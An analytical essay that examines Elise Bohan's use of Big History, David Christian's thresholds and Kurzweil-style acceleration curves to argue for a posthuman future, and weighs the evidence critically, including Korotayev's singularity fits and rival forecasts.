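# Elise Bohan's use of Big History to argue for a posthuman future

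## The two ideas Bohan joins, Big History and transhumanism

Elise Bohan is an Australian historian who argues that human beings are on their way to becoming, or making, something more than human. She places the present century in a history that begins with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and in which increasingly complex things appear, from stars and planets to living cells and cities. She thinks this history will continue. In her 2019 essay *On becoming posthuman*, she wrote that "barring any major setbacks, we will ultimately become superhuman", or else develop more advanced forms of life that will supersede us.

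She came to this view at Macquarie University in Sydney, where she taught a course on the universe's 13.8-billion-year history with David Christian, the founder of Big History, according to Writing NSW's *Elise Bohan*. Her doctorate was in macrohistory, her name for the same field. Fairer Disputations' *Elise Bohan* describes her doctoral work as the first book-length history of transhumanism. She then moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. She was a senior research scholar there when her book *Future Superhuman* came out in 2022, and she still listed that post in later biographical notes. The institute closed in April 2024.

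Bohan's thesis joins Big History, an account of what has happened, with transhumanism, a view about what people ought to do with technology. The two developed separately. Her claim is about what will happen, so it matters how well either one can support a forecast.

### Eight thresholds

Big History is the study of the past as one account running from the Big Bang to the present. Most historians work from written records, and most study recent centuries. David Christian, in *Primer*, a short introduction to the field, points out that this leaves out people who didn't write, other species and the planet itself. He is a historian of Russia by training and began to teach Big History at Macquarie in 1989. He argues that nobody could have put the story together much earlier. Scientists learned to date events older than writing only in the 1950s, by using the breakdown of radioactive atoms, and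 cosmologists found the crucial evidence for the Big Bang in the 1960s. He calls the result a modern "origin story", a scientific counterpart to the creation stories that most societies have based their teaching on.

Christian gives this long story shape by dividing it at eight thresholds, points at which the right ingredients and conditions produce something new and more complex. He calls the conditions Goldilocks Conditions because they have to be just right. The scheme is newer than Big History itself. Fred Spier, who taught Big History at Amsterdam and had worked closely with Christian in the 1990s, traced it in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* (2022) to an audio course of about 2008 and a 2011 TED talk, with which Christian and Bill Gates launched an online course for secondary schools. The dates below come from that course's introductory reading, OER Project's *What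 Makes Big History…BIG?*, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Threshold | Approximate date | Time to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago | 100 million years |
| 2. Stars | 13.7 billion years ago | 700 million years |
| 3. New chemical elements | 13 billion years ago | 8.5 billion years |
| 4. Earth and the Solar System | 4.5 billion years ago | 700 million years |
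| 5. Life | 3.8 billion years ago | 3.8 billion years |
| 6. Collective learning | 250,000 years ago | 238,000 years |
| 7. Agriculture | 12,000 years ago | 11,700 years |
| 8. The modern revolution | 300 years ago | 300 years so far |

Collective learning began nearly four billion years after life. Farming followed a quarter of a million years later, and the modern revolution of global trade and industry came another twelve thousand years or so after that, three centuries ago. These dates are rough. An older version of the course, from the Big History Project, put collective learning at 200,000 years ago and the modern revolution at 200 years ago, but the intervals still shorten with those dates. Across the first four thresholds in the table, the intervals lengthen, from 100 million years to 8.5 billion, and they begin to shorten steadily only after life appears.

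The apparent acceleration also depends on which eight thresholds were chosen. Spier wants the scheme dropped, partly because nobody has set out criteria for what counts as a threshold. Photosynthesis, the move of life onto land and the control of fire all brought new complexity, but none of them is on the list. The Cambrian Explosion, a burst of animal evolution over 500 million years ago, is also missing, although the glossary in OER Project's *The Next Threshold*, the closing lesson of the course, uses it as its sample threshold. Adding such events would break the long gap between life and humans into shorter ones and make the later acceleration look gentler. By Spier's figures, human history began seven million years ago and covers about 0.05 percent of the time since the Big Bang, yet it contains three of the eight thresholds (he counts four).

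Defenders of the scheme told Spier that the choice was arbitrary but worked well in teaching. That seems a good enough reason for a syllabus, but not for extrapolating from the gaps, because the gaps depend on the choice. Some of the acceleration appears whatever list one uses. The human population rose from perhaps seven million at the end of the last ice age to about 900 million in 1800 and nearly eight billion in 2020.

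### Complexity in a universe that runs down

It's odd that complexity should rise at all. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never falls. Christian, in *The Ninth Threshold*, admits that against this background the appearance of stars and people looks like magic. The way out is that the law applies to the total:

ΔS(system) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

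The first term can be negative, meaning the system becomes more ordered, as long as the disorder of the surroundings grows by at least as much. Flows of energy make this possible. Eric Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, describes galaxies, stars, living things and societies as islands of order in a growing sea of disorder. Each takes in usable energy, uses it to hold itself together and gives off waste heat. Without this flow, a star collapses, a plant shrivels and a person starves. The expansion of the universe helps by providing ever more cold, empty space to absorb the heat.

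Chaisson, an astrophysicist, also wants a number for complexity. He proposes energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per unit of time and mass. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts from a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A human brain of 1.35 kilograms runs on about 20 watts, or 15 watts per kilogram, some 75,000 times the Sun's figure. This ranking agrees with most people's sense of what is complicated, but a full two-kilowatt electric kettle weighs perhaps 2.5 kilograms and scores 800 watts per kilogram, so energy rate density can't be the same thing as complexity.

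More important for Bohan, the physics leaves much open. Chaisson writes that thermodynamics specifies "what can happen not what necessarily will happen", and he calls the path from the Big Bang to humankind aimless and meandering. Energy flows permit complexity but don't guarantee more of it. Spier complains that Christian neglected this explanation in his TED talk and later work. He is too harsh about the later work, because Christian (2017) made flows of energy one of his three key ideas in *Complexity, Energy and Information in Big History and Human History*, according to the chapter's abstract.

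The birth of stars shows how a threshold works. About 380,000 years after the Big Bang, the universe had cooled enough for protons and electrons to form atoms, mostly hydrogen and helium. In OER Project's *Threshold 2*, the ingredients for stars are clouds of these atoms and gravity. The condition that let stars form was a slight unevenness. According to the Big History Project, some regions were a thousandth of a degree hotter than others, and gravity magnified the small differences because slightly denser regions pulled in more matter. The clouds heated up as they shrank. At roughly 10 million degrees Celsius, the figure in Big History Project's *The Big History of Everything* (2014), atomic nuclei began to fuse, and the energy they released held each cloud up against its own weight. The cloud was now a star, which lasts as long as fusion keeps supplying energy. Stars then forged heavier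 elements, which became ingredients for planets like the Earth.

The word "threshold" is nearly literal for fusion, which needs very high temperatures that physicists can specify. Spier accepts this for the making of elements inside stars, but notes that nobody can state the conditions for life, humans or farming in the same way, and that chance probably played a considerable part in all three. A ninth threshold made by people would be more like farming than fusion.

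### Collective learning

From the sixth threshold on, the driver is what Christian calls collective learning, the human ability to share and store knowledge so that it builds up over generations. *Collective Learning as a Key Concept* describes this as each generation accumulating more innovation than the next one loses. Other animals also learn from one another, and groups of chimpanzees differ in how they crack nuts, but their discoveries don't build up over thousands of years. Christian attributes the difference to human language, which lets people pass on what they know.

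A useful genetic mutation arises by accident and spreads only to the descendants of the animal that carries it, one generation at a time, whereas a useful technique can spread to anyone who hears of it, and people can improve it on purpose within a single lifetime. The spread of techniques also reinforces itself, because better farming supports more people, more people have more ideas, and ships and telephones connect them. In *Christian Explains the Uniqueness of the Learning Species*, an extract on New Learning Online, Christian writes that our species "has moved beyond Darwinian rules". Bohan starts from the same idea in her 2019 essay, where she writes that biological evolution is no longer the major driver of change in the biosphere and that a toolmaking species is now in control.

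Spier also objects here that people forget collectively as well as learn. Skills die out and complex societies collapse, and a scheme that counts only gains omits these losses. Whether gains exceed losses needs to be checked for each period, including the present.

### Christian's ninth threshold

Christian thinks the Earth is turning into a "conscious planet", and this, rather than a posthuman future, is his candidate for the ninth threshold. He compares the planet to a body, where most things happen without thought but the owner can decide to lift an arm. The tides and the slow rise of mountains go on as before, but billions of human beings now make decisions, about greenhouse gases for instance, that shape the planet's future. In his template, the ingredients for this threshold include a planet so full of life that one species has gained the power to change it. The Goldilocks Conditions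 are that members of that species can pool their knowledge and work together on a planetary scale.

Christian offers the conscious planet as the most likely next step, but he expects some readers to disagree and says that nobody can know. He is hopeful that it will be good for people because humans learn well and have a record of cooperating, and he writes that "personally, I believe Threshold 9 will turn out well". Spier records that in Christian's book *Origin Story* (2018), the ninth threshold is a sustainable world order, with a question mark after it. Elsewhere, Christian speculates that genetic engineering and implants may one day split humanity into posthuman species, but he treats that as something that might follow the conscious planet.

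The school course leaves the matter even more open. In the last lesson, pupils consider Christian's proposal and then invent their own ninth threshold, including its ingredients and conditions. This sounds like a good exercise, but it also suggests that the first eight thresholds do little to narrow down the ninth. If a class of teenagers can fill in the template in thirty different ways, the template is not by itself evidence for any of their answers.

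### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits. In RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022), a New Zealand radio interview, Bohan contrasted it with humanism, which she described as improving people through culture, including education, higher learning and the arts. Transhumanists are "on board with all of that", she said, but would also alter human biology with tools such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. Her near-term examples are medical, such as eliminating the disorder behind cystic fibrosis or slowing ageing, while the long-term aim is "to become more and other than human".

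Bohan dates the transhumanist movement to roughly 1990 and associates it with the philosopher Max More and the computer scientists Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky. The biologist Julian Huxley had already popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he imagined humanity transcending itself while remaining human.

A posthuman is a nonhuman being that is descended from or made by humans and exceeds human abilities. This definition covers two different futures. In one, people change themselves step by step until their descendants are another kind of creature. In the other, people build machines that surpass them, and humans may or may not survive afterwards. Bohan's thesis allows for either, which makes it more likely to come true but also makes it harder to know whether to welcome the future it describes.

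Humanism and transhumanism are hard to separate in practice, and Bohan uses this in her argument. She points out that antibiotics, Caesarean sections and in vitro fertilisation would all have seemed extreme to some of our ancestors, and expects that people will likewise protest against life extension and then accept it fairly quickly. She may well be right about acceptance, but patients who take antibiotics remain human, and growing used to new medicine is weak evidence that people will become posthuman.

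Bohan takes a pattern in the past from Big History and a posthuman future from transhumanism, and to connect them she has to infer the future from the past. OER Project encourages pupils to make this kind of inference, and says that an opinion about the future formed by looking across the thresholds is "more than a random guessing game". Yet people who know the same past well expect different futures. Christian hopes for a wisely run Earth. The International Big History Association points out that over 99 percent of the species that have ever existed are extinct, and warns of a possible loss of complexity. Bohan expects superhumans, or their replacements. This disagreement raises the question of whether anyone can use a pattern in the past to work out which of these futures will happen.

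## Her doctoral thesis and two essays of 2019

Bohan first planned her doctorate as a history of both Big History and transhumanism. In a 2016 essay for the International Big History Association's *Origins*, she said she would compare the two movements and ask whether transhumanist ideas deserved a larger place in the scientific story of the universe. Her background was in English literature, and her master's thesis had examined Charles Darwin, Carl Sagan and other scientists as tellers of a modern origin story.

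Bohan noticed that big historians and transhumanists tell nearly the same story. Big historians divide it into thresholds and many transhumanists use Ray Kurzweil's "epochs", but both versions run from physics and chemistry through life, humans and industry to the future. By her own account, both movements rely on the same body of science, so their agreement adds little evidence that the pattern is real.

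### A history of an idea

By the time Bohan finished her thesis, its subject had narrowed to transhumanism. *A history of transhumanism* (Bohan, 2018) has three parts and runs to 414 pages. Christian was her principal supervisor. According to the abstract, she begins with "proto-transhumanist" thinkers from the Scientific Revolution to the late twentieth century, then follows the first modern transhumanist movements. In the last part, "Why transhumanism matters", she argues that transhumanist ideas and technologies are already fundamental features of the modern world and that "we should take them very seriously".

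Other historians of transhumanism start earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2005 article *A History of Transhumanist Thought* begins with ancient desires and quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola before reaching Francis Bacon's scientific programme of 1620. Bohan's later start fits her test for who counts as a forerunner. In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, a later article that draws on the thesis, she accepts someone as a strong forerunner only if there is evidence that they wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Someone who wished to live forever would therefore qualify only if they wanted to do so through technology, such as medicine.

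Friedrich Nietzsche fails it too, although he wrote about a "Superman" who would surpass humanity. Scholars have published at least eighteen articles and chapters on whether he belongs in the history of transhumanism. Bohan finds one firm line of influence, through Max More, who co-founded the first large transhumanist movement in the late 1980s and says that Nietzsche shaped his thinking. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner suggests that Nietzsche might have embraced genetic engineering. Bohan replies that this is possible but that Sorgner faces "a heavy burden of proof". This is careful history, and her own claims about what our descendants will become need at least as much proof.

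A history of this kind can show that transhumanist ideas are old, that they grew into organised movements and that they matter now, but not that the future they describe will arrive. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and now millions of them do it every day. Inventors also spent centuries designing perpetual-motion machines, and none of them works, because the laws of thermodynamics rule them out. A historian in 1700 could have documented both ambitions at length without learning which would succeed, because answering that took physics and engineering.

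Her conclusion that people should take transhumanism seriously needs much less support. Bostrom argues that even someone who thinks revolutionary technologies are quite unlikely to arrive soon should pay attention to them, because their effects would be so extreme. The closing argument of the thesis holds up by this reasoning, but it doesn't support Bohan's stronger claim, made a year later, that people will become superhuman.

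### An origin story for voters

Bohan (2019), in *How Big History Could Change the World for the Better*, argues that teaching Big History to everyone could make humanity safer. She presented the paper at a one-day meeting at the Australian National University in July 2018 and published it, after peer review, in a special issue of the International Big History Association's *Journal of Big History*. The guest editor, Ian Crawford, noted that some of the papers reported original research while others offered personal reflections, and Bohan's is, as she says, mostly reflection.

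She begins with the public's poor grasp of science. People in Western countries, she writes, are astonished by someone who has never heard of Shakespeare or Kim Kardashian but sympathise with someone who can't explain natural selection. In one survey she cites, 37 percent of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of scientists. In another, 80 percent supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, although nearly all food contains it. She doubts that such a public will press its governments to plan for pandemics, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence.

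Bohan thinks telling people to study more science won't be enough, because science is hard and human brains aren't built to think about billions of years or things too small to see. People prefer stories about other people. As Christian writes in the same issue, people learned from traditional origin stories who they were and what roles they should play. Big History can do the same job with scientific content. It can teach people about the age of the universe and natural selection in a form they like, and since it isn't the story of any one nation, Bohan hopes it will help them see one another as kin. She expects people who have absorbed it to think on a global scale and give their governments a reason to plan ahead. Such a shift, she writes, "might even make the difference between human survival and extinction".

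School hours are limited, so something would have to go. Bohan loves Shakespeare but doubts that his plays are the best use of a teenager's time.

Her evidence comes from teaching the thirteen-week first-year course at Macquarie in 2016 and 2017, which usually had between 150 and 300 students. Most of the students in her own classes were studying humanities, and they often told her that they had hated science at school. Few could explain natural selection at the start. By the end, many wrote on their feedback forms that their worldview had changed. Bohan calls her experiences anecdotal, says she can't make concrete claims about how much students retain, and describes the lack of data on the social effects of these courses as "conspicuous". She adds that Joseph Voros, who taught Big History in Melbourne, had reported similarly encouraging feedback.

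The feedback is decent evidence that the course can interest students who dislike science, but it provides very little support for the rest of the argument. End-of-term forms can't show what students will remember in five years, let alone how they will vote. A university could run a better test by randomly assigning students to Big History or an ordinary science course, then asking them two years later to explain natural selection and to divide a public budget between present needs and preparing for pandemics. Without something like this, the claim that a changed worldview leads to better policy is a guess.

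There is also some reason to doubt that step. The physicists who built the atomic bomb knew far more science than most voters do, yet they still built it. Some of them later campaigned to control it, which counts in Bohan's favour.

Another difficulty is that a good origin story may not be accurate. Lineweaver (2019), in *Cosmic Perspectives and the Myths We Need to Survive*, points out that evolution favours brains that hold useful beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. He thinks big historians carry an extra burden because they write for a single species, and a human audience "naturally yearns for the largest role possible for humanity". He also questions the belief that people are stewards of the Earth, which he attributes partly to an illusion of control. A story in which humans take charge of evolution would appeal strongly to this audience, which is a reason to check it carefully,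 though it may still be true.

### From fish to "mind children"

Bohan tells a story of this kind in *On becoming posthuman*, which the Australian magazine *Griffith Review* published in May 2019. Bohan begins by telling readers that their ancestors 185 million generations ago were fish, and that their descendants "will not be human forever".

In the opening, Bohan argues that species change and that ours will too. Species used to change by biological evolution, usually over a great many generations, but a toolmaking species now holds "the evolutionary reins". People didn't plan to take this role, though they are increasingly aware of it. Their newer tools include gene editing and artificial intelligence, and for the first time they may be able to transcend human nature within a single lifetime. She therefore forecasts that, barring major setbacks, people will become superhuman or be superseded.

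Bohan describes the second outcome with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children". He expected them to become as complex as human beings "within the next century" and eventually to go beyond everything people know. Bohan extends the image, writing that the machines will be "our post-biological offspring" and that their human parents "will fade".

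The image of parents and children makes replacement look like inheritance. Something of humanity would carry on, in ideas and designs instead of genes, and most parents hope their children will outlive them. But parents fade because they age, whether or not they have children. Even if machines came to surpass people at everything, something else would still have to make people disappear, such as defeat in a contest over land and energy, or a general decision to stop having babies. Either could happen, but the image gives no reason to expect it.

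### Change without a direction

Our fish ancestors were also the ancestors of frogs and snakes, and only our line went on to build computers. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, and tapeworms have lost their guts. Most lines died out. The fact that species change implies at most that our distant descendants, if we have any, will differ from us. They could be cleverer, or less clever and better at surviving heat.

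Patomäki (2019), in *Mythopoetic imagination as a source of critique and reconstruction*, criticises Big History as a whole for similar ambiguities. He considers two storylines about the cosmos, one centred on death and the other on the prospects of life and culture, and argues for the second.

Bohan could answer that technology provides the direction that biology lacks, but that would make the fish much less relevant to her argument. Tools do improve, and she wrote in 2016 that they had grown exponentially more sophisticated over two million years. But the 185 million generations are a record of what natural selection did, and if technology has taken over, we can infer little from them about what comes next.

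People have cleared forests, moved species between continents and warmed the climate, so it's fair to call them a main driver of change in the biosphere. But a farmer with a satellite-guided tractor still has much the same body and brain as an ancestor who gathered wild grain. Bohan's conclusion follows only if technology comes to drive human evolution as well, which gene editing makes possible but not certain. Meanwhile, biological evolution continues, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

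If humans control a driver of change, they can also slow or redirect it. Parliaments cannot stop natural selection, but many have banned the editing of embryos. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries outlawed human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Such bans may not last. The better argument for expecting technology to keep advancing is that control is divided among rival companies and governments, which may each continue for fear that the others will. This argument is serious, but it rests on present incentives and would be just as strong without Big History. It also weakens the claim that humanity is in control.

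Bohan's best reply is that she already allows for choice. Her forecast has a proviso, and she calls it "imperative" that people develop scientifically informed worldviews, which would be odd advice if their actions couldn't matter. In her earlier essay for the International Big History Association, she said that knowledge of the past gives "some very important clues" but can't tell us exactly how the future will unfold, and that it is "up to us" to make intelligent decisions if we want to survive and prosper. Her more modest claim in that essay, that radical change is "eminently plausible", seems right.

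The proviso is also a problem, because it isn't clear what counts as a setback. If Bohan means only disasters such as nuclear war, then she is predicting that people who are free to remain human will choose not to, or will let machines replace them. Our fish ancestors and the power of modern tools can't support a prediction about that choice. If a decision to remain human also counts as a setback, her forecast is almost empty, because she is predicting only that people will become superhuman unless they decide against it. Calling that decision a setback also assumes that becoming superhuman was the goal. A society might use gene editing to cure inherited diseases and then deliberately stop, and its citizens could reasonably think they had achieved what they wanted.

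## Her 2020 chapter on accelerating change as the next threshold

A year after her essay about fish and "mind children", Bohan made a version of the argument that depends on the speed of change. In *Threshold 9*, Bohan (2020) sketches a story of Big History's next threshold, limited to the coming hundred years. According to the abstract, new technologies are changing institutions, relationships and ideas of what it means to be human so quickly that many people risk "future shock", the futurist Alvin Toffler's term for the stress of too much change in too short a time. She concludes that humanity "badly needs a global roadmap for the future".

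The roadmap has to cover climate change, population and the loss of species, but also artificial intelligence and the exponential growth of technology. Bohan describes the near future as a transhuman era, in which social, technological and planetary change accelerate and humans and machines converge. She adds a provisional list of twelve major topics to explore.

Bohan uses two ideas about acceleration, the Great Acceleration and Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, to justify bringing all of history since the Big Bang into planning for the next hundred years. She needs a justification because a century is less than a hundred-millionth of that time, and somebody planning for 2120 would normally start from the trends of recent decades.

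### Two ideas about acceleration

The Great Acceleration is the steep rise since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the Earth. Earth scientists usually present it as a set of 24 graphs. Half show human activities, such as fertiliser use and dam building, and half show changes in the planet, such as rising carbon dioxide in the air and the loss of tropical forest. World population, one of the 24, rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to more than eight billion today. These trends will not necessarily continue. Population growth, for example, peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

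Kurzweil's law is that evolution and technology speed up because each advance helps to produce the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. *Accelerating change*, an encyclopedia article, gives the law as the claim that the rate of change in a wide variety of evolutionary systems "tends to increase exponentially". Kurzweil therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its first years. If the rate doubles every decade, ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years of progress.

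The Great Acceleration covers about 75 years and includes a lot of damage, so on its own it could as easily end in exhaustion as in superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's law extends the pattern back to the first cells and forward past 2100, so Bohan's use of deep history in this chapter depends mostly on whether his law is true.

In 2022 Bohan told RNZ that new technologies go through cycles of hype and disappointment, and gave self-driving cars as an example. She said that information technology moves in "S curves going boom and bust over time", but that overall progress tends to be steady or to accelerate.

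An S-curve is the path of something that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it nears a limit. Vacuum tubes followed one, and when engineers could do little more to improve them, transistors replaced them and began another. A series of such curves can add up to exponential growth if a better successor keeps arriving in time. Passengers went from horses to trains to propeller planes to jets, each faster than the last, but no faster successor has lasted. Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. A series of S-curves can also level off as a whole. According to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the volume containing Bohan's chapter, one contributor treats Big History as a chain of S-curves inside one large S-curve.

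### A curve with an end date

Andrey Korotayev, who edited that volume with David LePoire, tested Kurzweil's law in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025). He started from 27 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used in a graph. The milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, through the first flowering plants and the first orangutan to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to about 1995.

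Korotayev turned the gaps between milestones into rates. If the next milestone came 100 years later, the rate was one divided by 100, or 0.01 milestones a year. He then looked for the curve that best fitted these rates and found, after rounding an exponent of 1.003 to 1:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.28 for the best exponential curve.

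The formula describes a hyperbola. As t approaches 2029, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the rate grows without limit, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve doesn't have one. Korotayev remarks with some surprise that Kurzweil, who called his curve exponential, failed to notice that his graph contained a true singularity. The table compares the formula with a rate that starts from the same value in 2009 and doubles every ten years.

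| Year | Hyperbolic rate (milestones a year) | Exponential rate (milestones a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2019 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2024 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 2028 | 2.05 | 0.38 |
| 2029 | no finite value | 0.41 |
| 2039 | −0.21 | 0.82 |

Both rates double between 2009 and 2019. The hyperbolic rate doubles again by 2024 and once more by mid-2026, whereas the exponential rate doubles every ten years and never becomes infinite. After 2029 the hyperbolic formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense as a count of milestones, so it can't describe what comes next.

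The curves differ because they involve different kinds of feedback. In exponential growth, the increase is proportional to the current level, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. In Korotayev's hyperbola, it is proportional to the square of the current level:

dy/dt = y² / 2.054

When the rate of change doubles, it starts to rise four times as fast, like a bank balance that earns a higher interest rate as it grows.

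The exponential curve's poor score is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it looks. Korotayev's fitted curve doubles roughly every 700 million years, so it could not match the changes of the last few thousand years. The score rules out a single doubling time for the whole history of the galaxy, but technology could still have grown exponentially since 1900.

### How a list can make a curve

Under the formula, the wait for the next milestone is always a little less than half the time left until 2029. Starting from 1995, this puts further milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. A supporter of the theory could suggest CRISPR gene editing for 2012 and the mRNA vaccines for 2020, but a sceptic could reject both because there is no agreed rule for deciding whether they count.

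Modis had the same freedom when he chose the original 27 milestones. If they are sorted by age into tenfold bands, from 100 to 1,000 years ago, from 1,000 to 10,000 and so on up to ten billion, every band contains two to four. Any list spread this evenly will produce something close to a hyperbola that ends near the present, because the gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time remaining. Change may really have happened at this pace, but a person making a list may also give about as much attention to the last thousand years as to the nine thousand before them. The list includes the first orangutan, probably because orangutans are our relatives.

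The starting point matters too. Modis's original list began with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out. Including it, at 13.8 billion years ago, would put a gap of 3.8 billion years before the Milky Way and one of six billion years after it, so the series would begin by slowing down. Kurzweil's choice is defensible. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, separate a decelerating history of matter after the Big Bang from an accelerating history of life. But the law then applies only to life on one planet, not to the cosmos as a whole.

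If compilers favour recent events, they should find a singularity close to their own time whenever they live. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated such a date and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* expresses the general suspicion that a singularity will always appear to be about to happen and so will never come.

Korotayev had similar doubts, and says he still has many complaints about how Modis selected and dated the milestones. He changed his mind about the overall pattern because of a second list, 20 "biospheric revolutions" that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of Modis's work. The two men had no sources in common, and their lists match only weakly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, with a singularity in 2027 and an R² of 0.999.

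This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Modis simply manipulated his dates. It's weaker against a bias that both men might share, since both were people looking back from about the year 2000. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) addresses that charge separately by considering the Weber–Fechner law, by which people notice proportional differences more than absolute ones. An added kilogram is easier to notice in a one-kilogram bag than in a twenty-kilogram bag. Similarly, a century seems long if it is recent but trivial if it was a billion years ago. He accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that real acceleration is the main explanation for the two lists.

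A fairer test would fix the rule for choosing milestones before anyone looks at the dates. Researchers could, for example, ask biologists to rank changes in living things without telling them what the ranking is for. Until somebody does this, the close fit is weak evidence about the history of life, because the way the milestones were chosen could have produced it.

### What happened to the population curve

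Korotayev's best evidence involves no choice of milestones at all. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years. They calculated when it would become infinite and called their article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In Korotayev's version, the population in millions is:

N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

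For 1960 this gives 3.2 billion people, close to the true figure of about three billion, and the R² for 1000 to 1970 is 0.996. A plausible cause is that collective learning reinforces itself.

For 2020 the formula gives 31 billion, about four times the real number. The curve had begun to fail in the early 1970s, and on the predicted Friday a little over eight billion people were alive. The trend ended without a disaster. Couples in one country after another had fewer children, often because women had more schooling and could get contraception. Bohan's 2019 forecast made an exception only for major setbacks, but this trend ended after many centuries because people made different choices, which few would call a setback.

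Korotayev, the scholar who has done most to establish the curve, draws the same lesson for technology. He thinks the singular date marks an inflection point, after which change continues but no longer speeds up, and he argues that the slowdown began decades early, around 1973. He writes that there is "no reason" to expect the future the curve seems to predict, in which technology accelerates by many orders of magnitude near 2029.

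His dates have changed, however. In an interview for IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he said that one singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the next would come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years, after a new burst of acceleration from 2030. He reached a similar date in a study with Leonid Grinin and Anton Grinin, which used only technological milestones and put the singularity in the early twenty-second century. Others in the debate have calculated dates of 1981, 2004 and even 3930.

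In 2025 Korotayev also used the curve in nearly the opposite way. *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, which he wrote with Akaev and Ilyin, puts the probability of human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029 "close to one", because these dates coincide with the curve's singular date. This is a strange reason, since a curve fitted to flowering plants and steam engines contains no information about machine learning, though AI may well reach that level in those years. Korotayev himself had warned against taking the agreement between the dates too seriously.

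### Disagreement among people who accept the framework

Modis, who supplied the milestones for Kurzweil's graph, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. According to Harper, he calls forecasting a singularity "pure speculation". In 2002 he predicted that the pace of change would soon begin to fall. With twenty years' more data, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own S-shaped trend puts the next one around 2033. He suggests it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which sounds a lot like Bohan's transhuman era. He and Kurzweil disagree about whether the milestones after that will come closer together or further apart. But his finding that nothing since 1995 deserves a place on the list is also a judgement that another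 compiler could dispute.

The economist Graeme Snooks denies that the curve is hyperbolic. According to Harper's account of his chapter, Snooks argues that other scholars have applied poor evidence to overly simple models, and that detailed data show an exponential trend. If he is right, there is no date at which change becomes infinite. His work has nevertheless been cited as support for such a date. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reports that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated a crucial turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev checked this claim and found that Snooks, the Australian, had never tried to calculate a singularity, that Kurzweil hadn't formally extrapolated the curve, and that Panov's own method had given 2004.

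Joseph Voros, a physicist turned futurist in Melbourne, derives a very different next threshold from the same eight. He presented the argument at a conference in Moscow, with slides titled *Profiling 'Threshold 9'* (Voros, 2013). In the full paper, he treats the human thresholds as changes in energy use. Foragers lived on the energy in wild food, farmers on crops and animals, and industrial societies on coal, oil and gas. Fossil fuels are finite, so he defines the ninth threshold as the time when they are no longer the main source of energy.

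Voros then sorts possible futures into four types, taken from the futurist James Dator: continued growth, collapse, a society disciplined by shared values or scarcity, and transformation by technology or a change of consciousness. Kurzweil's singularity belongs to the last type. Voros thinks that without a breakthrough in energy or some other surprise, the most probable future is a slow descent over decades or centuries as energy becomes scarcer. Societies would probably become simpler.

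He may have underrated the breakthrough. The price of solar panels has fallen by around 90% since 2010, and his comparison of future people to "energy farmers", who harvest power where they live, now looks more plausible than his forecast of decline. Still, his method is no less rigorous than Bohan's. He traced energy through the thresholds and found a limit, while she traced technological change and found acceleration. Historians can't use the thresholds to decide which of these to trace. In *Threshold 9*, Gosline (2026) traces human consciousness instead, and proposes that chemical, digital and symbolic technologies are now taking it across the ninth threshold.

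### The pace of AI and Bohan's fallback claim

Measurements of progress in AI can't settle whether Kurzweil's law is true. They cover at most a few decades of one industry, and over such a short period an exponential curve, a hyperbola and the early part of an S-curve can look alike. They also track things like computing power or test scores, whereas Korotayev's formula counts milestones. Even a very steep rise in computing power or test scores would be weak evidence for a trend over billions of years.

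Bohan also makes a fallback argument that avoids most of these problems. She argues that even if a technological singularity never occurs, the immediate future will bring enough social disruption that people will need a common framework to understand it and imagine what might follow. Harper describes her as treating transhumanism as a result of the coming singularity, but Bohan's abstract allows for large changes without one.

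This is the most convincing claim in the chapter. It requires only that AI and other new technologies change work, medicine and relationships a good deal within a few decades, and evidence from those fields can support it without appeal to the history of the cosmos. Big History might still be a useful framework for teaching people about such changes.

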